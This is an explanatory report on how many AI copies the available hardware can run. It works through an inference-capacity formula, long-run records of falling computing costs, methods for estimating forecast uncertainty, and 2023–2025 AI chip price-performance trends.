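# How falling hardware costs and faster chip design affect the number of AI copies that can be run

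## What is counted, and the formula behind the count

Anyone who has an AI system's file can copy it for almost nothing, but each running copy occupies computing hardware for as long as it works. Replication capacity is the number of copies that the available hardware can run at the same time. It grows when chips get cheaper, companies install more of them, or programmers find ways to run the same system with less computing. Forecasters want to know this number because a shortage of labour holds back economic growth. No country can double its human population in a year, but, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out, companies can and do double their stock of AI chips.

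In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the human brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (a MIPS is a million computer instructions per second) and asked when a machine that powerful would be worth buying. The largest supercomputers of the day were within a factor of a hundred of that figure, but he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for far less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. His chart of computers since 1900 showed computing per dollar rising a thousandfold every ten years by the late 1990s, and on that trend he expected suitable machines in the 2020s.

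Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, a summary of a 2009 workshop session with the roboticist James Albus and the economist Robin Hanson, applied the same reasoning to the price of a human-level AI. It predicted that an AI costing a million dollars in 2020 would cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, give or take a decade. The post attributed this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But for the price to fall a thousandfold in ten years, computing per dollar must double every year. If it doubles every 18 months, the million-dollar machine still costs about $10,000 after a decade, and if it doubles every two years, about $31,000.

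The price list also assumes that the software already exists. Grace (2015) noted that if Moravec's estimate was right, and hardware mattered a lot more than software, the robot revolution would already have happened, which it had not. Replication capacity is therefore the number of copies that could be run if a system with some stated ability existed.

### Cheap to copy, costly to run

Moravec also noted that developers may train a program for months or years, but each customer's copy is "born" with its education complete. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is likewise much faster to copy than to train. It consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. With 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the file takes up 140 gigabytes, and a data-centre link that carries 50 gigabytes a second moves it in about three seconds.

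Using the file takes far more work. The model handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, so a 300-word email is roughly 400 tokens. The work is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. For each token, the hardware performs about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition (Erdil, 2025, *Inference economics of language models*). For a model with 70 billion parameters, that makes 140 billion FLOP per token and 56 trillion for the email. Another email of the same length takes the same amount again. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

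Running a trained model, for example when a chatbot answers a request for a recipe, is called inference, as distinct from training, the months of computation that produced the model. Hardware speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. To add up different kinds of chips, forecasters convert them into H100 equivalents, as Dean (2025) does in *Compute Forecast*.

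A copy is one running instance of a system, doing its own work at a stated speed. A file on a disk does not count. A chip can hold the parameters once and use them to serve hundreds of separate conversations, each of which counts as a copy.

This sharing is what makes inference affordable. In Erdil's simplest case, one chip and short texts, the time per token is the longer of two times: the time to read all the parameters from memory, and the time to do the arithmetic for every request in the batch. The reading takes equally long for one request or a hundred. The two times balance at a batch size of

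b* = p × C / (2 × B)

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's speed in FLOP/s and B the number of bytes it can read from memory each second. For an H100 with two-byte parameters, b* comes to about 280. An 8-billion-parameter model on that chip would give each user around 225 tokens a second, whether the user had the chip alone or shared it with 279 others. A lone user would occupy the whole chip and use about 0.4% of its arithmetic.

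Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real workload achieves. Serving one request occupies an AI chip for nearly as long as serving a full batch, so utilisation is low when batches are small. Actual services fall well short of the ideal batch size, and Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 30% for inference.

### The formula

With these terms in hand the count is a short piece of arithmetic:

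N = K × s × u / c

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplies an example for most of the terms.

| Symbol | Meaning | OpenAI in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| K | Total speed of the installed hardware | About 1.1 million H100 equivalents |
| s | Share that runs copies, as opposed to training and experiments | About 44% |
| u | Utilisation | 5% to 30% |
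| c | Compute per copy: the FLOP/s that one copy needs at a stated speed and ability | FLOP per token × tokens per second |

For the whole world, K is the installed stock, meaning all AI chips in use at a given time. Unlike yearly chip sales, it includes chips sold in earlier years that are still in use.

Multiplying K by s gives about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference. Epoch AI estimates that, after accounting for utilisation, this hardware delivers around 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If, for illustration, each copy produces ten tokens a second at 300 billion FLOP per token, then the compute needed per copy, c, is 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the number of copies, N, is about 40 million. At a hundred tokens a second, N is about 4 million.

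Those are counts of copies, and a copy does not necessarily do the work of one person. Epoch AI's headline estimate, which converts tokens into human working days, is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It covers only tasks that the models of the time could do. Because the interval is so wide, a forecast that gives a single number is hard to trust.

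### Growth factors multiply

Because the formula contains only multiplication and division, the effects of changes in its terms multiply. If the hardware doubles and the compute per copy halves, the number of copies quadruples. Using less compute for the same ability on the same hardware is a gain in software efficiency.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, applies this to recent trends. The computing available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year and inference efficiency about tenfold, so the "AI population" at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year. However, the two inputs may overlap. The tenfold figure comes from prices: the price of reaching a given score on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.04 within three years. Such prices fall when software improves, but also when chips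 get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. Cheaper chips are also one reason companies have more hardware, so multiplying the two figures counts part of the gain twice. If chips gave 1.4 times more computing per dollar each year, as Dean assumes, removing that gain would lower the 25 to about 18. The tenfold figure is also supported by a rough rule that links more efficient inference to progress in training, which does not depend on prices.

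A fall in one factor can also cancel a rise in another. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) reports that AI researchers worked on ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s and on ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. Computing per dollar rose steeply over those decades, but the money per project shrank about as fast, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. A forecast based on hardware prices alone would have overestimated that power throughout the period.

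### Number against speed

One copy running at ten times human speed uses about the same throughput as ten copies at human speed, since both produce the same number of tokens in a day. In practice the fast copy needs more hardware, because fast service requires small batches, which leave some of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

Dean considers 1,000 units of an imagined 2027 inference chip running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If the chips are set up to run as many copies as possible, they run 440,000 at 45 tokens a second each. Set up for speed, with each instance of the model spread over ten chips, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls to about a fifteenth. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the links between the chips cause no delay.

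Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time to read its parameters but lengthens the time the chips spend exchanging results, so past some point adding chips slows the model down. Erdil's simplified model puts the top speed on H100s at about 234 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model, using 26 chips. For GPT-4, based on an outside report of its design, it gives 56 tokens a second on 173 chips. By these estimates, buying more H100s would not make either model run faster. So c is not fixed for a given system, and a count of copies is incomplete without their speed. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own estimate does not account for this.

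One fast copy can be more useful than several slow ones because some work has to be done in order. Suppose a project takes 100 working days at human speed, with 20 days of steps that each need the result of the step before and 80 days of work that can be divided freely. Ten copies at human speed finish in 28 days, while a single copy at ten times human speed finishes in 10. The fast copy can do the ten slow copies' jobs one after another, but the slow copies cannot divide the dependent steps among themselves.

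This makes it risky to multiply the number of copies by their speed and treat the product as a measure of progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times faster than a human. The interviewers counted this as a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. Their first takeaway was that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. Faster thinking does not shorten an experiment that takes a week to run on the available chips.

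### Three different questions

"How many copies could run?" can mean at least three things, and people often answer one while asking another.

The easiest question to answer is how many copies a fixed budget buys. The number depends on price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys after inflation. Moravec's thousand-dollar brain and the Foresight price list both concern this question, as do comparisons with wages. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* estimates that a $1,000 "brain" that runs 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour, while it could earn several hundred times that. By this estimate, Moravec's threshold looks far too strict, because replacing a person would be profitable at a much higher hardware price. Epoch AI similarly estimates that an hour of debugging, which costs $50 to $100 in an engineer's pay, would cost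 $1 to $10 with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, if the model can do the work.

The number of AI copies one company can run depends on the chips it has and how it divides them between training, experiments and inference. This number matters for whether a single developer could suddenly put millions of AI researchers to work on its next system. The number the whole world can run depends on the total stock of installed chips, which in turn depends on factories, electricity and total investment.

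Growth in the number of copies depends on whose copies are counted. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, from 10 million to 100 million H100 equivalents. He expected the leading company's computing to grow about fortyfold, because its share of the stock would also rise about fourfold. He expected computing per dollar to rise 1.4-fold a year, so a fixed budget would buy only about 2.5 times as much by the end of the period. If compute per copy stays the same, the number of copies therefore grows about 2.5-fold for a fixed budget, tenfold for the world and about fortyfold for the leading company.

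An estimate for a future year can proceed in this order:

1. Establish how fast computing has become cheaper over the long run.
2. Measure the price-performance of current AI chips, which need not follow the record of ordinary computers.
3. Find out how long a chip takes to design, and whether faster design would make computing cheaper or only bring the next chip forward.
4. Work out K from prices, spending, factory output and the rate at which old chips leave service.
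5. Choose s, u and c, state the speed and ability of a copy, and divide.
6. Check the growth rates against physical limits, electricity supply and the money that buyers can raise.
7. Allow for feedback, since copies that help to design and build hardware can raise the number of copies.
8. Carry the factors forward to 2050, with a range for each.

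## The long record of falling computing costs

Records of how much computing a dollar buys go back to the days of clerks and mechanical calculators. That amount has risen in every decade since the Second World War, but at very different rates, so a forecast depends heavily on which years and which measure the forecaster picks.

### From clerks to microprocessors

The longest series is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), which covers the price and performance of 253 devices, from hand calculation in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life, at 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding running costs. After inflation,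 the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

Nearly all of the fall in computing costs came after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times better than a skilled clerk, and Nordhaus found no clear downward trend in cost before the war. From 1945 on, the gain averaged 45% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, so each year multiplies the cost by e^−0.45, or 0.64, which is a fall of 36% a year and tenfold in about five years.

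The rate varied widely around this average. It was only 22% a year in the decade after 1975, but 74% a year in the decade after 1985. A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated from the previous ten years would have expected computing to become about nine times cheaper by 1995. On Nordhaus's figures, it became about 1,700 times cheaper. Nordhaus left the cause of the earlier slow period as an open question.

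A series this long has to join different tests of speed: addition times for the early machines, instructions per second for mainframes, and suites of real programs for modern computers. Nordhaus checked the combined series by having a desktop computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times faster than a person by this direct test and 410 billion times faster by his index, a small difference for a gain that large.

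AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares an earlier version of Nordhaus's series with three others. The series agree fairly well on the growth in MIPS per dollar since the 1940s. A tenfold gain took about five years in Nordhaus's data and in Muehlhauser and Rieber's (2014), and 5.6 years in Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008). In the later decades, a tenfold gain took 3.5 to 4 years in all four series.

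That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nordhaus's series and Muehlhauser and Rieber's both draw on data that Moravec collected. The fourth series is a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious after failing to confirm its 2015 entry. The price listed there was less than a tenth of the lowest price AI Impacts could find. Only two of the four series had any data after 2002. When AI Impacts later looked at prices from about 2011 to 2017, it found that they were taking 10 to 16 years to fall tenfold.

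### Why the series disagree

Estimates differ partly because they measure computing in different units. Sandberg and Bostrom used the same processor prices to calculate that instructions per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and floating-point operations per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. Over half a century, that difference compounds to a factor of about 270. AI models run on floating-point arithmetic, so the slower figure is more relevant for counting copies.

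Even tests of the same kind can give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared 30 personal computers on two commercial benchmarks over 11 months. For the same machines, performance per dollar rose 38% a year on one benchmark and 24% on the other, and the publishers could not tell him why.

Prices are as hard to compare as speeds. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809. Drives, ports and cases get cheaper more slowly than processors do, so whole-computer prices fall more slowly than chip prices. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) uses chip prices, but its sources mix launch prices with prices that appear to come from Amazon and eBay. A launch price is fixed, so it doesn't reflect later drops in the street price as a chip ages, or jumps during a shortage. Rental prices are also affected by competition.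 Amazon's cloud computers in Britain got cheaper fastest around late 2013, when a rival entered the market.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law, which is often used to explain the whole record, concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number had been doubling every year, and he subsequently lengthened the interval. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip, in 1971, and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of November 2000, which is a doubling about every two years.

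Putting more transistors on a chip does not necessarily make each one cheaper. If a chip with twice as many transistors costs twice as much, each transistor costs the same as before. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* therefore treats the fall in chip prices as a separate, though closely related, observation.

Transistor counts do not determine computing speed. Between 1982 and 2001, by Nordhaus's measure, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply. Coyle and Hampton found that processor performance since the late 1990s grew more slowly than the law would imply. The cost of computing was already falling fast in the age of vacuum tubes, two decades before Moore made his observation. So one cannot predict from transistor counts alone whether computing will keep getting cheaper.

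For several decades, smaller transistors made chips faster because of a second trend, Dennard scaling. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit in the space of one. Under Dennard scaling, each of the four uses a quarter of the power, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. Designers could therefore add more transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip.

Around 2004, transistors kept shrinking but their power use stopped falling in proportion, and heat limited clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Chipmakers turned to chips with several processors, or cores. Graphics processing units (GPUs) take this approach much further. They were designed to draw video images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Machine learning needs similar arithmetic, and researchers began using GPUs for it around 2010. Google later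 built the tensor processing unit specifically for the matrix calculations in machine learning.

Parallel chips suit work that splits into many pieces, such as running thousands of AI copies.

### Slower gains after 2005

To extend Nordhaus's record to 2022, Coyle and Hampton matched benchmark scores for general-purpose processors (CPUs), mostly in high-end servers, with chip prices. From 2000 to 2005, the cost of computing on CPUs fell at a rate of tenfold every five years. The decline slowed to tenfold every 11 years between 2005 and 2015, and to tenfold every 71 years after 2015.

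The rates in these papers cannot be compared directly, because Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms and Nordhaus uses natural logarithms. Coyle and Hampton give the rate of decline in computing costs from 2000 to 2005 as 19.5% a year, and Nordhaus gives his postwar average as 45%. Both amount to a fall of 36% a year.

The 71-year figure is an average over four benchmarks with different trends. Two of them measure how long a single task takes, and on the one for floating-point work, computing became more expensive after 2015. The other two measure how many tasks a machine completes in a given time, which is closer to what matters for running many copies. On those two, the cost kept falling tenfold every 20 to 24 years, still far more slowly than in the early 2000s.

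Computing costs fell faster for GPUs. In a 2022 study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that this was partly because laboratories were spending more on better chips.

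| Series | Hardware and period | What a dollar buys | Years for a tenfold gain | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | All computers, 1945–2006 | Standard computations | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Nordhaus | All computers, 1985–1995 | Standard computations | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPUs, since the 1940s | FLOP/s | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2000–2005 | Benchmark score | 5.1 | 1.5 |
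| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2005–2015 | Benchmark score | 11 | 3.4 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2015–2022 | Benchmark score | 71 | 21 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2006–2015 | FLOP/s, 32-bit | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2015–2022 | FLOP/s, 32-bit | 12 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI | GPUs, 2006–2021 | FLOP/s, 32-bit | 8.2 | 2.5 |

Epoch AI's comparison table also lists doubling times of 2.32 and 4.4 years from earlier work. These cover different hardware, so the gap between them doesn't show a change over time. The 2.32-year figure is for CPUs since 1940 and matches the tenfold improvement every 7.7 years that Sandberg and Bostrom found. The 4.4-year figure is Bergal's (2019) estimate for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic. For 16-bit arithmetic with a combined multiply-and-add step, which suits AI better, Bergal got 1.8 years, but Epoch AI put little weight on that estimate because it rested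 on nine data points.

The last three rows of the table come from the same 470 GPUs. Epoch AI fitted one straight trend and concluded that a doubling time above three years was implausible. Coyle and Hampton allowed the trend to change in 2015 and estimated a doubling time of 3.7 years for the later period. Their 95% interval runs from about 2.7 to 6 years, so the data don't establish whether the doubling time is above three years. Over 25 years, computing per dollar would grow about 1,100-fold if it doubled every 2.46 years, but only about 110-fold if it doubled every 3.7 years.

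The start date of the slowdown is also uncertain. Coyle and Hampton's working paper puts it in the mid-2010s, although its CPU figures show the pace halving after 2005. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), puts it in 2010. Before fitting the trend, Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the years when it could bend, so their rates are averages over fixed periods and cannot be used to identify the year of a change.

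How fast the overall cost of computing fell depends on the mix of chips in use. When Coyle and Hampton assumed that GPUs had grown to half of all computing by 2022, the combined cost after 2015 fell at nearly six times the logarithmic rate of CPUs alone. When they assumed 5%, it fell barely faster than the cost of CPUs. AI copies run mostly on GPUs and similar chips, so the GPU rows are the better guide to their cost, though those rows end before most of the chips that now run AI went on sale.

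### How wrong an extrapolation is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to put a range around a projected cost. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly step, which is negative when costs fall, and the shocks are random with a standard deviation of K. After a bad year in a random walk, costs continue from their new level instead of returning to the line as they would in an ordinary trend model, so errors build up.

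Suppose a forecaster projects t years ahead from m yearly changes. The shocks still to come contribute a variance of K² × t. The forecaster also does not know μ exactly. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it over t years multiplies that by t². Together:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (t + t²/m)

Most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks when the forecast covers fewer years (t) than the record (m), and from not knowing the trend when it covers more. For a 25-year forecast from eight yearly changes, the shock term is 25 and the trend term is 78.

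For example, Farmer and Lafond's transistor price data cover 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. The central forecast for ten years ahead is a change of −5 in the logarithm of the price, so the price falls by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The term in brackets is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, and multiplying it by 0.24² gives a variance of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.855. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or a factor of 5.3, in either direction, so the forecast is that transistors will become between 28 and 790 times cheaper.

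Even that range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data, using the five most recent yearly changes at each date to forecast up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including hard disks, solar panels and Japanese beer. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because each year's change tended to resemble the previous year's. Their correction for this widens the range in the transistor example to between 16 and 1,400 times cheaper.

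The tests partly support extrapolation. Longer records gave better forecasts, which is a reason to prefer decades of data to the latest few years. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though the difference could have been chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. But Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that had shown no statistically significant improvement. Their results are therefore little help in estimating how likely a technology is to stop improving permanently.

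The method also assumes that the average pace stays the same. If computing costs overall fluctuated only as much as transistor prices, the acceleration Nordhaus recorded after 1985 would have been far outside even the corrected range.

Some forecasters predict costs from cumulative production instead of time, on the theory that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that this improves forecasts only slightly. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

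### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nordhaus closed his 2007 paper by remarking that the history of computing showed "no slackening of innovation". His data ended in 2006, about two years after Dennard scaling broke down. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, CPU costs were by then falling at less than half their earlier pace, but a couple of years of price data could hardly have revealed the slowdown.

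In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that hardware matching one common figure for the brain's computing power, 10^18 FLOP/s, cost $100,000 an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, that hardware would cost $100 an hour, what a well-paid person earns, by 2027. For the highest figure, 10^25 FLOP/s, the date was 2055. AI Impacts knew of no evidence at the time that prices were falling more slowly, but its later data showed a slower decline from about 2011. At the rate Epoch AI measured for GPUs, the two dates would be about 2040 and 2097.

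Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 "brain" in the 2020s has proved more accurate, although in 2009 he pushed the date back to between 2029 and 2039 because cost reductions had slowed. AI Impacts converts his estimate of the brain's computing power to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At the group's 2017 prices, $1,000 bought between 1% and 100% of that. Starting from a tenth, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, improvement at Epoch AI's rate would reach the full amount in 2025. His original date was therefore about right for the hardware, as long as graphics chips count.

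Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is extended. Sandberg and Bostrom asked when a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s, and got 2019 from the trend for supercomputers and 2042 from the trend for ordinary computers. Based on AI Impacts' prices, a million dollars bought at most a thirtieth of that speed in 2017, so 2019 was too early.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. The chips in Epoch AI's data became about 4.5 times faster over a typical five years. Cotra (2020) assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years around 2025. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years is close to that, but it supports the assumption only weakly because it covers the years up to 2021 and Cotra was forecasting later ones. Her own figure for 2008 to 2018 was a doubling every three to four years.

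AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) asks when hardware will do as many computations as a brain at no greater cost. Its answer was a 30% chance that this had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. The calculation divides the computing per dollar that a brain provides (H) by what hardware provided in 2017 (C), then finds how many years of growth by a yearly factor R would close the gap:

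T = ln(H/C) / ln(R)

For H, the group assumed that a brain performs 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and that a person costs $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over three years of nonstop work. For R, it used a range from 1.16 (the recent slow trend) to 1.78 (the older fast trend). The simplest version of the calculation gives a range from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it. The 41-year figure assumes the slow rate, and at the fast rate the same gap closes in under 11 years.

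The H100, a later chip, allows a rough check. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 10 to 340 H100s match the group's range for the brain. To keep the total within $2.6 million, an H100 must cost less than $260,000 at the low end of the range and less than about $7,600 at the high end. H100s have sold for tens of thousands of dollars, so human-level hardware has arrived by the low estimate of the brain's computing power but not by the high one. Better records of chip prices cannot narrow that gap, because it comes from uncertainty about the brain.

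## Measuring how fast AI chips are getting cheaper

The long price records end before most of the chips that now run AI went on sale. Newer studies cover these chips, and their estimates of the yearly growth in computing per dollar range from 30% to about 70%. The studies include many of the same Nvidia chips, and their results differ mainly because the researchers defined price and performance differently.

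### Two ways to state the same rate

Some researchers report how much more computing a dollar buys each year, and others report how far the price of a fixed amount of computing falls. The two percentages differ. If a dollar buys 49% more than it did a year ago, last year's amount of computing now costs 1/1.49 of its old price, or 67 cents on the dollar, which is a fall of 33%. In general:

price fall = 1 − 1/(1 + gain)

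By the same formula, a 37% gain in computing per dollar is a 27% fall in price. Two of the estimates below are "30% a year", but one is a gain in computing per dollar and the other is a fall in price. Over ten years, a 30% annual gain multiplies computing per dollar by 14, while a 30% annual fall in price multiplies it by 35.

### What counts as the price

Most AI chips have no single list price, so Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid around the time each chip began to ship in volume, using reported deals, executives' statements and the value of large orders. It uses a price of $30,000 for the H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, and a single price across all years for every other chip.

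Google and Amazon design their own chips and have mostly kept them for their own data centres. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar in late 2025 as Nvidia's GB300, the chip buyers were spending the most on. Part of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin, and an outside customer could not have bought the TPU at Google's cost. A forecast of how many AI copies Google can run should therefore use Google's costs, while a worldwide forecast should use the average cost across all buyers.

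The price of a chip alone leaves out network switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land, according to Epoch AI. To include some of these costs, Epoch AI has also divided the inflation-adjusted price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. Rahman (2024) reports the result in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. That estimate dates from October 2024, before Nvidia's next generation of chips sold in large numbers, so including the server is not the only reason it is lower than later estimates.

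Electricity makes less difference to the trend. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of storing AI-generated images with the cost of regenerating them. It prices Nvidia's B200 at $40,000, and its energy figures imply a power draw of about 1,000 watts. At the paper's electricity price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 40% for cooling and power delivery, a B200 that runs nonstop uses about $980 of electricity a year. Five years of electricity would add about an eighth to the purchase price. The energy per operation has also been falling by 31% a year, almost exactly as fast as the price per operation, so counting electricity raises the cost of a copy but barely changes how fast that cost falls.

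### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

In August 2026, Epoch AI published a study of 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of all the chips sold that quarter by the total spent on them. The result therefore gives more weight to chips that buyers spent more on.

Performance here means the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, or binary digits, in each number. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At a price of $26,000, that is about 6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar.

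After inflation, the average dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations a second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters grows 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

The improvement was very uneven. Until mid-2024, most spending went on the H100 and the similar H200, and computing per dollar grew only 6% a year. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, accounted for about a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and about four fifths a year later. During this changeover, computing per dollar grew by roughly 100% a year. On average, chips bought in 2024 provided 23% more computing per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 provided 91% more than those bought in 2024.

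### Why a three-year fit can mislead

The 49% rate is now the headline figure on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, so many forecasters will probably use it. But the data behind it cover only one change of chip generation, and the result depends heavily on the start and end dates. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, and a study that stopped in mid-2024 would have found 6%. By the end of 2025 the change to the new generation was nearly complete, and the quarterly figures imply that the average dollar bought only 2% or 3% more than in the quarter before.

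Some of the rise also came from a change in which chips people were allowed to buy. In early 2025, about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. It offered about a third as much computing per dollar as an H100, and its sales had stopped by the last quarter. Excluding the H20 reduces the gain between the first and last quarters of 2025 from about 45% to about 33%.

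Epoch AI's longer-run trend for AI chips is 37% a year, just inside the lower end of the 90% interval for the 49% estimate. The two rates are therefore statistically compatible, but over ten years computing per dollar grows 54-fold at 49% a year and 23-fold at 37%.

The study contains only two year-on-year changes, which makes a long-range forecast less certain. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to the number of years ahead, plus that number squared divided by the number of yearly changes observed. For a forecast ten years ahead, this gives 10 + 100/2 = 60 with two changes and 10 + 100/15, or about 17, with 15. The width of the range around the forecast depends on the square root of the variance, so with the same year-to-year volatility, the range is nearly twice as wide with the short record.

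One longer comparison supports the faster rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also an improvement of 49% a year. However, two chips are weak evidence of a trend, and the period includes a large one-off jump in 2017, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits built to multiply the grids of numbers that AI models use. The 37% trend looks like the safer central assumption for a long forecast, with 49% as a plausible faster case.

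### Memory has improved much more slowly than speed

A chip has to move a model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic circuits, so fast arithmetic is only useful if memory can keep up. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025 and fitted separate exponential trends to arithmetic speed and memory speed.

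Chip speed on 16-bit numbers (FP16) doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from memory, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Release prices doubled about every five years. Because speed grew much faster than prices, 16-bit speed per dollar rose 41% a year, while memory size per dollar rose 9% and bandwidth per dollar about 8%.

Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust the prices behind these figures for inflation. Epoch AI did, and without that adjustment its 49% becomes 45%, which brings the two studies closer together. The best Nvidia chip of each year improved slightly less per dollar than the whole range did, because the prices of top chips rose faster, doubling about every 3.4 years.

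Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia chips grew 62% a year, while Rahman's earlier *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* puts the growth at 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that such lower estimates give too much weight to rarely used chips and treat tensor cores separately from other arithmetic. A weakness of their own method is that it uses 32-bit speeds for chips from before 2016, when Nvidia chips had no 16-bit hardware. Their trend therefore includes the one-time gain from halving the length of the numbers, as well as the jump from tensor cores.

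Chips with too few requests to serve spend most of their time reading parameters from memory, so the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth can matter more for running copies than either trend alone. In an example from *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a single user of a 1.6-terabyte model spread over 20 H100s would use about 0.2% of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

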